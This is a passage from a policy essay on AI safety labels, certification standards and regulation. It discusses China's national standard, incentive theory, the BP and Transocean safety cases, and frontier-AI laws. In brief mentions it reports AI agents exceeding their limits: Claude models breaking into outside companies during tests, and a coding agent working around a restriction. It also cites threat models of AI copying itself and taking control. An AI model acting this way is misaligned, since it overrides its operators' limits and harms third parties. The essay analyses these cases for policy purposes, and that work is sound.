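| Violations of other people's rights, including health, reputation and privacy | 7 | 140 | 12% |
| Inaccurate or unhelpful answers in services with higher safety requirements | 2 | 40 | 4% |

The minimums total 1,130 questions, but the whole collection must have at least 2,000, so a provider can choose the subjects of the remaining 870. The three most plainly political risks (subversion, harm to the national interest or image, and separatism) must have at least 150 questions between them, or 13% of the minimums. Disclosure of trade secrets and violations of privacy and personal information must have at least 60 in total, or 5%.

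To pass, a model must give replies free of all 31 risks to at least 90% of a random sample of at least 1,000 questions. Because the score is an average across all the questions, a model can pass despite consistently failing on one risk. For example, if 60 questions in a collection of 2,000 were about leakage, a random sample of 1,000 would include about 30 of them. A model could fail all 30, answer everything else properly and score 97%.

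By the same arithmetic, a model could fail every question on the three political risks and score about 92.5%. But it would probably fail a separate test, in which the tester draws at least 300 questions from a collection of 500 or more that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse 95% of those drawn. The collection must include at least 20 questions on each of the 17 risks in the first two groups, so at least 60 cover the three political risks. If the collection has 500 questions and the model answers all 60, its refusal rate can't exceed about 88%. This second test doesn't have to include any questions on leakage.

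Keyword filtering also covers political content more heavily. The suggested method uses a list of at least 10,000 keywords, with at least 200 for each risk in the first group and 100 for each kind of discrimination, but sets no minimum for privacy. According to CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, a translation of the 2024 document on which the standard builds, some of the risks are recognised internationally, while others are specific to China's tightly censored internet.

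Personal data get more protection than the question counts suggest. For training data that contain personal information, an assessor checks at least 1,000 items or 10% of them, and every one needs the person's consent or another legal basis. A single item without either means failure, whereas the output test allows 100 bad replies in 1,000. The 90% pass mark applies to a model's replies before any filter, so users may see fewer failures.

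The standard limits how often a model may refuse harmless questions, a good safeguard that AILuminate and Microsoft's safety ranking lack. Its third collection consists of such questions, including some about China's political system, history and culture, and the model may refuse at most 5% of them. A provider therefore can't pass with a model that refuses to discuss anything sensitive.

The rules on factual error are much weaker. Providers must use technical measures to reduce mistakes, but the assessor only checks that the design documents include such measures, so a provider with a good plan could pass this review even if its model makes many errors. The only numerical check on accuracy is a set of at least 20 questions about gross inaccuracies, which count toward the 90% average.

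A compliant service must meet every expected result except a few optional ones. A service that fails to separate its training and operating environments therefore gets the same verdict as one that fails the output test. This rule sets a minimum for each item, but averages hide the differences within the largest item. The standard requires backups, but none of the 31 risks concerns what an agent does with its tools.

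The national standard also has no heading for loss of human control. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which the same standards committee published in 2024 and Chinese authorities updated in 2025, does discuss this risk. The 2024 version describes AI that might acquire resources, copy itself and try to take control from humans. But the framework is guidance and sets no pass rate for this risk, so a provider could work through the whole national standard without testing for it.

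The standard also has limited legal force, since the catalogue entry *Cybersecurity technology* (2025) classes it as recommended. But it supports the registration of services that could influence public opinion, which gives providers a strong reason to follow it. CSET doubts how far authorities can enforce its stricter parts when Chinese companies compete fiercely and update their models quickly. Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek helped draft the standard. They know the technology well, but they also had an interest in requirements they could meet.

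### What checklists do well

The best defence of checklists is that even crude requirements can prevent harm by making careless companies take precautions they would otherwise skip. A provider that has never tested its model, kept logs or made a backup will fail the Chinese standard until it does.

Checklists also make audits more consistent. Two inspectors should find it easier to agree on whether recruitment software keeps a log of its decisions than on whether it is safe. ANEC, which represents consumers in European standard-setting, supports the new quality management standard for a similar reason. In CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), ANEC welcomes the translation of legal requirements into "practical processes which can be verified" and expects stronger safeguards against unsafe, unfair or misleading AI.

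Small companies benefit most from being given specific steps to follow. A firm with six employees probably has no one who can design a safety evaluation from the words "appropriate level of accuracy". With a standard, it can follow a known procedure and reuse the results for several customers. The 2026 amendments also let all small and medium-sized companies use a simplified quality management system, which the Act had offered only to the smallest. This saves money, but a company's size is a poor guide to the harm it can do, since a firm with 200 employees can sell software that ranks a million applicants.

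A checklist is a good minimum because it costs little to complete, but that also means careless vendors can complete it, so it is a poor way to choose between sellers. Buyers still have to ask for results on the failures that would harm them most.

### Duties on the wrong company

A minimum requirement can even reduce safety if it falls on the wrong company. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows this with a game between two companies. A developer first builds a model with some level of safety. A specialist, such as the maker of a recruitment tool, then adapts the model and can make it safer. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the companies share the revenue. Each additional improvement costs more than the last.

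In the simplest version of the model, the developer raises safety to level b at a cost of b², and the specialist raises it from b to s at a cost of (s − b)². The product earns revenue of s. If the companies split the revenue equally, the developer's profit is s/2 − b² and the specialist's is s/2 − (s − b)². Without regulation, each company raises safety by 0.25, for a total of 0.50. The model's formulas can be used to compare this result with three possible rules.

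| Rule | Developer's level | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Specialist must reach 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Specialist must reach 1.00 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Developer must reach 0.50 and specialist 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A rule requiring 0.40 lowers the safety of a product that was already above that level. The developer knows that the specialist must reach 0.40 regardless, so the developer stops spending on safety. The specialist does all the safety work, makes much less money and stops at 0.40. With these numbers, any requirement above 0.375 and below 0.50 has this effect. Laufer and colleagues prove that in this version of the game, whenever both companies get a share of the revenue, there is some weak rule on the specialist alone that backfires.

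A requirement above the unregulated level can't backfire in this way. If it applies only to the specialist, though, the developer can take nearly all the profit. Rules for both companies work better in this example, doubling safety and raising each company's profit by a third. Each company would have liked to invest more if it could rely on the other to do the same, and the rules provide that assurance. This may help explain why some AI companies ask for regulation.

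The result depends on the strong assumptions that companies know each other's costs, always comply with the rules if they stay in the market, and earn more from a safer product. If customers paid nothing extra for safety, companies would voluntarily spend little on it, so a weak rule would have little spending to displace. Laufer and colleagues also simulated a version where companies invest in performance as well as safety. In one example with three specialists, a rule that applied only to the specialists reduced safety for two of them. The researchers have no data on whether real developers behave like this.

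The EU's rules are less one-sided than the rule that backfires because they place duties on both providers of high-risk systems and developers of general-purpose models. The providers, which often build on someone else's model, have most of the duties described here. A separate code covers the most capable models. For factual error, the GSA clause is closer to the rule that backfires, since a developer that never handles government data may have no duty under it.

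The model also combines all harms into one safety number, so an improvement by either company can substitute for one by the other. For many failures that isn't possible. Better training of the language model could not have fixed Muse's web addresses, and a recruitment company can do little about what a model has learned about pathogens. A regulator that gave each failure its own requirement could make the application builder responsible for the web addresses and the model developer responsible for the pathogen knowledge, so that neither could leave its share of the work to the other.

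## Whether common harms crowd out severe but rare ones

Weak rules can lead one company to leave safety work to another. Similarly, work on common failures could replace work on severe but rare ones within a single company. A joint safety label might encourage this. When one score or certificate covers everything called safety, a company can earn it by working on failures that are frequent, visible and easy to test. Severe but rare harms might then get less money and attention than they would under separate labels.

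Common harms crowd out severe but rare ones only if a company spends less on the rare harms under a joint label than it would under separate ones. A small share of the budget doesn't prove this, because the share can fall while spending rises. Suppose a company spends $100,000 a year on testing, $10,000 of it on severe but rare harms. It then adopts a joint certificate and raises the budget to $300,000, with $20,000 for the rare harms. Their share falls from 10% to under 7%, but the company spends twice as much on them. A cut from $10,000 to $5,000 would be stronger evidence of crowding out, though a company with separate labels might have made the same cut for other reasons.

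### Rewarding the task that someone can measure

The standard explanation of how crowding out could happen comes from economics. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies workers who have several tasks, only some of which their employer can measure. A bonus for measured results makes them work harder, but it also shifts their attention toward the tasks it rewards. In one of the paper's examples, teachers who are paid according to pupils' test results may concentrate on the basic skills in the test and neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

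Suppose an AI company employs a tester with two tasks. One is to find offensive replies, which the company counts. The other is to look for rare failures of AI agents, where months of careful work may produce nothing to count. The tester prefers to put in ten units of effort a week, because less is boring and more is unpleasant. If the tester puts in t units a week across both tasks, the personal cost is (t − 10)²/2 dollars, which is zero at ten units.

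Without a bonus, the tester works ten units. Only the total amount of work matters to the tester, who will therefore follow a request to spend five units on offensive replies and five on rare failures. If the company then pays $1 for each unit spent on offensive replies, the tester moves all five units away from rare failures, because each move earns $1 and takes no extra work. The tester also works one extra unit, stopping at 11 because $1 per unit wouldn't make up for any further effort. A bonus of one cent would add almost no extra work, but it would still move all five units away from rare failures.

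Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that the job is worthless to the employer if the unmeasured task gets no effort. For instance, if the value of the work is the product of the two efforts, the bonus reduces it from 25 to 0, even though the tester works harder than before. They prove that in such a job the employer does best to pay a fixed wage with no bonus.

This extreme result depends on effort being fully interchangeable between the tasks. To see what happens otherwise, let a be the effort on the measured task minus five and b the effort on the unmeasured task minus five. Let the tester's cost be a²/2 + b²/2 + cab, where c describes how the tasks interact. With c = 1, this is the same cost as before. With a negative c, work on one task makes the other easier. A bonus of $1.50 per unit on the measured task then has these effects:

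| How the tasks interact | c | Measured task | Unmeasured task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the cases below, without a bonus | – | 5 | 5 |
| Effort is fully interchangeable | 1 | 11.5 | 0 |
| The tasks partly compete | 0.5 | 7 | 4 |
| The tasks are independent | 0 | 6.5 | 5 |
| The tasks help each other | −0.5 | 7 | 6 |

In the last case, the bonus increases effort on both tasks. Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude more generally that the more the tasks complement each other, the stronger the reason to reward the measurable one. Some AI safety work probably fits this case. Better logs of an agent's actions would help a company investigate both a deleted folder and an attempt to avoid shutdown. But writing another thousand prompts about insults would do little to prevent a model from helping with a pathogen.

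The 1991 paper's evidence is about how companies pay people. Owners of franchised fast-food restaurants keep at least 90% of their sales, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit bonus for sales or profit. This fits the theory, since a manager with a large sales bonus might neglect the building and the brand, which belong to someone else. The pay difference suggests that companies worry about neglect of unmeasured tasks, but it doesn't show how much neglect a bonus causes.

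The theory also gives less support to separate labels than it first appears to. If the company gives each of the tester's tasks its own label but still pays a bonus only for work on offensive replies, the tester will still stop looking for rare failures, because the labels don't change how well the company can measure each task. Holmstrom and Milgrom instead recommend separate jobs, with one person doing the tasks that are easy to measure and another doing those that are hard to measure. The employer can then pay a large bonus for the measurable work without drawing anyone away from the rest. A joint label makes matters worse mainly when it lets good results on offensive replies count as evidence that the company has dealt with rare failures too.

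### The Texas City refinery

The best-documented parallel comes from the oil industry. On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, restarted a unit after maintenance and pumped flammable liquid into a tower for over three hours without letting any out. The gauge showed the level falling while the tower overfilled. Liquid shot out of an old vent stack and formed a vapour cloud that exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's investigation report, *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), puts the financial losses at more than $1.5 billion.

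Refineries distinguish personal safety, which covers slips, falls and vehicle accidents that usually hurt one person at a time, from process safety, which covers leaks, fires and explosions that can kill many people at once. BP judged both mainly by its rate of personal injuries, which was very low at its Texas City refinery. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that this rate misled BP about the danger of a major accident. Personal safety figures were also the only safety measures in the company's incentive programmes and plant goals. BP's version of the rate counted a death the same as an injury, much as AILuminate ignores how severe a violation is.

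On the board's recommendation, BP appointed an outside panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state, to examine safety at all five of its American refineries. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker Panel, concluded that improving injury rates had created "a false sense of confidence". BP collected some figures relevant to process safety, but apparently did not understand or accept what they indicated about the risk of a major accident. It also combined data as it passed them up the company, so formal reports to the division that ran refining and marketing no longer showed separate results for each refinery. An average safety score can hide an AI model's result on weapons in the same way.

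The Baker Panel credits BP with significantly improving personal safety, which is what the company measured. However, the panel did not investigate what caused the explosion, and it found that other companies also relied on injury rates to judge process safety.

The federal workplace safety regulator, OSHA, had a similar problem. It concentrated its inspections on sites with high injury rates, which, according to the Chemical Safety Board, reduced attention to less frequent but catastrophic accidents. An investigator quoted in Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP* said that OSHA conducted only one planned process safety inspection at Texas City, in 1998, even though the refinery had fatal accidents between 1985 and 2005. After the explosion, OSHA found 301 wilful violations and BP paid a $21 million fine.

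OSHA's inspections are probably the closest example of the problem attributed to joint labels, because the board directly connects attention to common accidents with neglect of rare ones. But OSHA had issued a separate rule on process safety in 1992. That was not enough, because the agency still used injury rates to decide where to inspect and had few inspectors trained to enforce the rule. An AI regulator with a separate rule for severe harms could make the same mistake if it chose which companies to inspect by counting chatbot complaints.

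Cost-cutting is a rival explanation for what happened at BP. The company set targets to cut the refinery's budget by 25% in 1999 and by another 25% in 2005, while much of the equipment was in disrepair. The central training department shrank from 28 people to eight. In 2002, engineers proposed connecting the vent stack to a flare, which would have burned off escaping vapour safely, but BP chose a cheaper option.

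A good injury rate may have made the budget cuts easier to defend, but managers also had warnings that did not depend on it. The same stack had released flammable material in eight serious incidents in earlier years, and neither BP nor the refinery's previous owner had investigated them. The refinery's key risks for 2005 included "Texas City kills someone". The Baker Panel did not have enough evidence to decide whether BP had ever deliberately withheld money from safety. Neither investigation estimates how much more BP would have spent on preventing explosions if it had tracked them separately.

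### Safety bonuses after Deepwater Horizon

A formula can reward executives even in a year with a disaster, as happened at Transocean, which owned the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon. The rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on 20 April 2010, killing 11 people, nine of them Transocean employees. Barr (2011) reported in *Bonuses come first at Transocean* that the company still called 2010 its "best year in safety performance", based on a few accident statistics.

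In a letter to the US financial regulator, Transocean (2011) set out the calculation. Safety determined 25% of an executive's target bonus. Half of that depended on the number of recordable injuries and illnesses per 200,000 hours of work. The other half depended on a severity score, which gave each incident between 1 point (minor first aid) and 30 points (a potential death). The injury rate was 0.74, slightly worse than the target of 0.73, and the severity score was 35.4, better than the target of 38. Under the formula, executives would have received 115% of their target bonus for safety.

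The severity score took account of how bad an accident could be, but the weights were too small for a disaster to change the score much. Suppose a company's employees work 40 million hours a year and nine of them die. Even if the company scores each death separately, the deaths add 270 points, which raises the severity score by 1.35. A fall of about 4% in the points for everything else would cancel that increase. The nine deaths would raise the injury rate by only 0.045.

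Because of the deaths, the directors on Transocean's pay committee overrode the formula and paid nothing for the injury rate, which reduced the safety payment from 115% to 67.4% of the target. The committee had also cancelled the safety payment in 2008, largely because of deaths. In 2009, four employees died on Transocean's rigs even though the company achieved its best injury rate up to then, and the committee cancelled the executives' bonuses entirely.

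These decisions weaken the argument that people who use a composite score stop noticing what it leaves out, because the directors noticed three years in a row. But they kept a formula with the same weakness, and they could correct its results only after people had died. The figures don't show that executives neglected the risk of an explosion in order to reduce minor injuries, so the case is much better evidence of a badly designed measure than of crowding out.

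### Whether fewer small accidents mean fewer large ones

A single "safety" label could do little harm if preventing common accidents also prevented rare disasters. The idea that preventing one prevents the other goes back to Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company. In 1931 he claimed that for every accident that causes a major injury, 29 cause minor injuries and 300 cause none. Safety managers often draw these figures as a triangle, with the major injury at the top, and conclude that a company can reduce major injuries by reducing the less serious accidents below them.

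The case for the triangle is that small and large accidents often have similar causes. *A chemical accident cause text mining method based on improved accident triangle* notes that companies have long used the triangle to guide safety management, and that British railways, German industry and Australian mines study near misses to find operator errors and faults in their systems. Near misses are far more common than disasters, so a company can use them to find problems before a disaster happens.

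But a ratio between small and large accidents doesn't show that reducing any kind of small accident will prevent large ones. Suppose a plant has 300 minor accidents a year, of which 290 are slips and 10 are small leaks from corroded pipes. Corroded pipes can also cause an explosion. Replacing them would remove that danger but cut the number of minor accidents by only 3%. New flooring that prevented 200 slips would cut the number by two-thirds without making an explosion less likely, so a manager who looked only at the total would buy the flooring.

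Texas City fits this explanation well. The low injury rate was misleading because most injuries have little to do with explosions. The eight earlier releases from the vent stack were less serious than the final accident, but they involved the same equipment and would have been useful warnings. Process safety specialists therefore recommend tracking near misses like these, along with early signs of trouble such as overdue inspections. Heinrich's idea is most useful when a company sorts its minor accidents by cause, which it can't do from a single combined total.

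The same distinction applies to AI. When a coding agent works around a limit to attach a screenshot, the incident is a warning about what a more capable agent might do with access to a bank's systems. A rude reply is much weaker evidence that a model would help someone make a pathogen. It would be stronger evidence if the two kinds of output shared a cause in training, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue they do.

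### How far the comparison with AI goes

Like BP's injury rate, AI safety labels combine results that a manager needs to see separately, are most sensitive to the most frequent failures, and often ignore how severe each failure is. They also give vendors a reason to focus on measurable results, since vendors can advertise a score.

AI testers can provoke some severe failures without harming anyone, whereas refinery inspectors can't set off an explosion to test a plant. A tester can ask a model for help with a nerve agent a thousand times and read the replies. Benchmarks can therefore easily cover help with weapons even though it is rare in ordinary use, and AILuminate has as many prompts for it as for hate. It is harder to test for failures that people don't know how to provoke, such as a loss of human control, and for failures that are too rare in ordinary use to measure with a test of reasonable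 size.

The harm also falls on different people. BP lost a great deal from the Texas City explosion, yet it had spent too little on preventing it. A company that buys an office assistant would bear almost none of the harm if the underlying model helped a stranger start a pandemic. It would have little reason to pay for tests of that risk, even if the risk had its own label. Buyers could therefore be spending little for reasons unrelated to how labels group the risks.

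A buyer may also be right to spend little on rare, severe harms such as help with pathogens, since the model's developer is better placed to test for them. If the developer does this well, the buyer should spend its own money on leaks and wrong answers. This division of labour doesn't arise at a refinery, where the same company has to prevent both falls and explosions. Crowding out would do far more damage at a developer or a regulator, because nobody else is likely to make up for the missing work.

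### What tests and research papers reveal

The contents of tests give a rough idea of where attention goes. Singapore's testing toolkit has far more prompts about toxic language than about weapons, and only two of AIUC-1's 51 requirements concern catastrophic misuse. But the number of prompts is a poor measure of effort, because a program can collect thousands of toxic sentences from the internet, while a chemist may need days to write a few good questions about nerve agents and judge the answers. Each count also comes from one document at one point in time, so it can't show whether the rare harms would have received more attention under separate headings.

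Counts of research papers have the same limitation. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh found that the group that included existential risk was the smallest of their eight, but much of the work in the larger groups could also help prevent severe harms. For example, their second-largest group, on lack of monitoring, includes methods for identifying the concepts a neural network uses internally. Someone could use these methods to find out why a model misclassifies photographs or whether it is deceiving its developers. The number of papers has also grown since 2016, so a topic's share can shrink while the amount of work on it increases.

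*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political harms of existing AI systems could make other existential risks worse. If so, work on some everyday harms would also reduce the chance of a catastrophe. The paper proposes ways this could happen but leaves estimates of their likelihood to later research, so it shows only that reducing common harms and preventing catastrophes need not compete.

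### The opposite charge

Many people make the reverse complaint, that talk of catastrophe distracts from the harms AI is already causing. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh think the recent focus on existential risk may have overshadowed decades of engineering work on reliable systems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can make documented social, political, economic and environmental harms less visible.

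*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) discusses one version of the distraction argument, in which warnings about extinction increase hype and investment, which then distract people from present harms. It examines whether hype and investment increased, whether the warnings caused the increase, and whether the increase led anyone to neglect current harms. ChatGPT may instead have attracted the investment, and the faster development that followed may have caused the warnings. The paper also points out that companies have recently expressed strong concern about immediate harms that affect their brands.

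A company that fears bad publicity will work hard to prevent offensive replies whether or not a safety certificate mentions them. If it spends little on catastrophic risks, concern for its brand may explain this better than a joint label does. This possibility weakens the case against joint labels, which needs evidence that the label changed the company's spending.

Experiments have tested more directly the opposite claim, that warnings about catastrophic AI risks distract people from current harms. In 2025, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Participants saw news headlines about AI, some of which presented it as a catastrophic risk, and then said how concerned they were about various harms. The headlines about catastrophe increased concern about catastrophic risks without reducing concern about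 current harms. Participants were also much more worried about immediate harms than about existential ones.

This is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry, so that more concern about one risk must mean less about another. However, the experiments tested whether concern about catastrophe displaces concern about everyday harms, while the objection to joint labels is that common harms crowd out severe but rare ones. Concern is also easier to expand than a budget. Someone answering a survey can be very concerned about every risk on the list, but a tester who spends an hour on offensive replies can't spend the same hour on weapons. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* therefore treats the result as evidence about individuals and leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

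Common harms could crowd out severe ones in some places, while the reverse happens in others. A newspaper with room for one AI story might choose extinction because it is dramatic, while a compliance department might focus on offensive content because it has a test for that. Neither may happen if interest in one kind of harm brings in money and staff that later go toward the other.

### How to measure it

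None of these studies measures crowding out in AI purchasing. The theory shows how it could happen, and the refinery investigations show that a safety measure based on common accidents can mislead a company and a regulator. The experiments on AI measure people's concerns, and the counts of prompts and papers don't include a comparison with separate labels.

A simple experiment could supply that comparison. Researchers could give purchasing managers the same description of an AI product and ask them to divide the same imaginary budget for further tests. Before dividing it, half would see one overall safety grade and half would see a separate result for each failure. Suppose managers who see separate results give an average of 10% to severe but rare harms, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. About 180 managers in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a drop to 7% among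 those who see the overall grade.

Real budgets would be more convincing than imaginary ones, which people can divide badly without losing anything. Researchers could collect invoices and staff hours for each type of failure from AI vendors before and after they obtain a certificate such as AIUC-1, and from similar vendors that never apply. If spending on severe harms fell only among the certified vendors, the certificate would be a likely cause. But any certificate takes staff time that a company could have used for something else, so to test whether the grouping was responsible, researchers would also need vendors whose certificates each covered one type of failure.

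## Ways to keep the risks apart, and what they cost

Buyers and regulators can separate the risks without waiting for experiments on crowding out. Other industries and some governments already separate risks through profile labels, minimum standards, separate laws and separate institutions. The drawbacks range from extra hours of testing to leaving no one clearly responsible for some kinds of harm.

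### A letter for each risk

A profile label shows a separate result for each risk and gives no overall grade. In April 2022, VDE, Germany's association for electrical engineering, published VDE SPEC 90012, a method for producing one. *VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation* (Hauschke and Hildebrandt, 2022) gives a product five letters from A to G, one each for transparency, accountability, privacy, fairness and reliability. The scale comes from the energy labels on household appliances, according to VDE (2022).

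The assessor answers questions under each heading, such as whether the company has documented where its data came from. Each answer scores from 0 points (A) to 6 points (G). The assessor averages the points within each criterion, then averages the criteria to get the letter for the heading. For some questions, a single G gives the whole criterion a G.

These floors don't apply at the next step, where the label averages unlike criteria into one grade for privacy and another for fairness. The privacy criteria are how the company processes data, how it protects personal data, and how it handles consent. A product with an A for processing and consent but a G for protection averages 2 points, which is a C for privacy. Two of the three fairness criteria concern working conditions in the supply chain and ecological sustainability, so a company could offset a biased model with well-paid data labellers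 and efficient servers.

The five headings also predate the current generation of chatbots and agents, and none specifically covers offensive content or unsafe actions. VDE sets no minimum grade, but buyers can set their own. A supplier can have one component assessed so that its customers don't have to repeat the work.

It is unclear whether people would use five letters. The best evidence comes from food labels. In 2018 the nutrition researcher Manon Egnell and colleagues asked about 12,000 people in 12 countries to rank foods by nutritional quality, first without a label and then with one of five labels. Nutri-Score, a single letter from A to E, improved the rankings most. Traffic-light labels, which show fat, sugar and salt separately, came second. But the task suited a single grade because it asked for one overall ranking. Someone with high blood pressure needs to know how much salt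 a food contains, and Nutri-Score lets fibre offset salt in the grade. Some of the researchers had helped to develop Nutri-Score.

Pierre Dubois and colleagues (2021) tested four nutrition labels in French supermarkets and found that their effects were, on average, 17 times smaller than in comparable laboratory studies. Nutri-Score again did best, raising purchases of the healthiest third of products by 14%, but it had no effect on purchases of the rest.

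A company may spend weeks choosing an AI system, while shoppers choose a pizza in seconds, so purchasing managers could make better use of details than shoppers can. They may still skip the details when they have twenty bids to read. A sensible compromise is to print the worst letter grade largest, with the others beside it.

### Floors in car safety

Euro NCAP crash-tests new cars and gives each one a single star rating, but a car can't make up for a serious weakness in one area with high scores in the others. It scores each car out of 100 in four areas: safe driving, crash avoidance, crash protection and post-crash safety. Under the full rules in Euro NCAP's *Overall Assessment Protocol* (2026), a car needs at least 80 in every area for five stars, 70 for four and 60 for three. A car with 95 in the first three areas and 65 in the last has a weighted average of 92 but gets only three stars.

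Further limits apply within the areas. A car that scores at least 80 in every area still can't get five stars if a critical part of the body, such as a passenger's head and neck, gets the worst colour rating in its crash tests. Euro NCAP still uses a weighted average, but only to choose the best cars of the year.

Euro NCAP has also relaxed its minimum scores. In 2026 a car needs only 60 for safe driving and 70 for crash avoidance to get five stars, which gives manufacturers time to adapt. Euro NCAP also allows up to 5 surplus points to be moved between neighbouring areas, though not to or from post-crash safety. It says this makes the rating more stable, and that technologies in neighbouring areas partly address the same crashes. These small, capped transfers are much less dangerous than averaging, which sets no limit on how much a strong score in one area can offset a weak score in another.

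If a buyer sets a minimum score for each test, a good product can fail by chance, and the more tests there are, the more likely this is. Suppose a buyer requires at least 95% correct results on each of five AI tests, and a product's true rate is 96% on all of them. With 200 items per test, the product has an 82% chance of passing any one test, but only a 37% chance of passing all five. With 2,000 items per test, the chance of passing all five rises to about 95%. Separate minimums therefore need much larger tests than a single average does, or a margin for error that lets some worse products through.

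### Separate laws for severe risks

Since 2025, several governments have written rules specifically for the most capable AI models. They identify these models mainly by the number of arithmetic operations used in training, which is easier to measure than how dangerous a model is.

| Rule | Severe harm | Models covered | Reporting of incidents | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code, safety and security chapter | Weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, plus other risks the provider identifies | Those with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Voluntary, but the law behind it is enforceable |
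| California, SB 53 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident | Above 10²⁶ operations; most duties need revenue above $500 million | 15 days | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Same as California | Same as California | 72 hours | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | No fixed list; risks over the system's life cycle | From 10²⁶ operations | Company must monitor and respond | In force since 22 January 2026, with fines suspended for at least a year |

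Under the second part of California's definition, the model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped the control of its developer or user, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Large developers must publish a framework that describes how they assess these risks, set thresholds and respond to incidents. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) copies the definition almost word for word but requires the framework to describe these practices "in detail". Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the governor wanted to bring the state's original law into line with California's.

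These laws are precise, which helps developers know when they apply, but the thresholds are high. The Claude models that broke into outside companies during tests acted without close supervision, which fits part of the definition. However, Anthropic described no deaths or injuries and nothing close to $1 billion in damage, and it faulted the models for recklessness, not for deceiving their developer. Anthropic probably wouldn't have had to report the break-ins as critical safety incidents under either state's wording. A law that covers only disasters can therefore leave out reports of near misses that would help prevent them.

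Companies also write much of their own standard. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California has no systematic way to check whether they follow it, and must rely on whistleblowers, the press and the attorney general's suspicions. Another bill, in the New York State Senate, would add minimum standards for these company-written frameworks.

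The EU has stronger powers. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission can evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine a provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Providers can use the code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act, though Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* notes that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Each identified risk must be judged separately. According to CSET, a provider must keep adding safeguards until every risk is acceptable, so a good result on cyberattacks can't make up for a bad one on weapons. The provider still sets the criteria for what is acceptable.

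The main drawback of keeping the risks apart is the expertise it requires. In July, the unit that would evaluate models had 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Commission sent its first formal questions to providers on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). It has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had and what they changed afterwards. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also summarises an open letter urging the EU to build the capacity to verify companies' statements, because the most demanding duties rely on providers' own declarations.

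### The harms left off the list

The loudest complaint about the EU code was that its third draft, published in March 2025, made it compulsory to address only four risks. Center for Democracy and Technology's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) objected that discrimination and harm to privacy were optional, although the AI Act's definition of systemic risk includes effects on fundamental rights. In the *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), politicians who had negotiated the Act told the commissioner responsible that voluntary treatment of these risks "was never the intention". Center for Democracy and Technology's letter *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025) made the same objection about child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent. EU lawmakers later banned systems that produce either.

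According to Gilbert + Tobin's *EU's General Purpose AI Code*, the drafters justified the change by arguing that a general-purpose model has many uses its developer can't foresee, so the companies that build products on it should be responsible for effects on rights. This argument works well for recruitment software, where discrimination depends heavily on how an employer uses the scores. It is less convincing for stereotypes that a model learned in training, because a small software company can't remove them.

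The final code is a compromise. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that providers must look for possible risks to health, safety, fundamental rights and society, and give particular attention to the four named risks. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* reports that Brando Benifei, one of the Act's negotiators, said important provisions on rights had survived.

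The different start dates make the division worse. The Commission could act against developers from August 2026, but the duty of some organisations to assess how a high-risk system affects people's rights starts only on 2 December 2027. For the 16 months in between, many everyday risks lack the AI-specific enforcer that severe risks have, although data protection and discrimination law still apply.

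The complaint is weaker in American states, because a catastrophic-risk law there adds to other laws. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* contrasts the RAISE Act with most state AI laws, which concern bias, discrimination or consumer deception. South Korea put both kinds of duty in separate articles of one act. Its rules on "high-impact" AI cover uses such as hiring, lending and healthcare, whatever the size of the model. This arrangement suits a legislature that worries about overlooking one group of harms, though the maximum fine of 30 million won, about $20,000, is tiny for a large developer.

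### Separate institutions

Britain and the United States narrowed the scope of their AI safety institutes in 2025. The British institute had originally planned to cover biased output and other social effects as well as weapons and loss of control. It became the AI Security Institute and dropped its focus on bias, but kept its work on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and other severe risks. It also added a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office.

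The institute's work changed less than its name. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said the work would not change. The institute continued to study social effects, and in December 2025 its researchers and their partners published experiments with nearly 77,000 people on how chatbots change political opinions.

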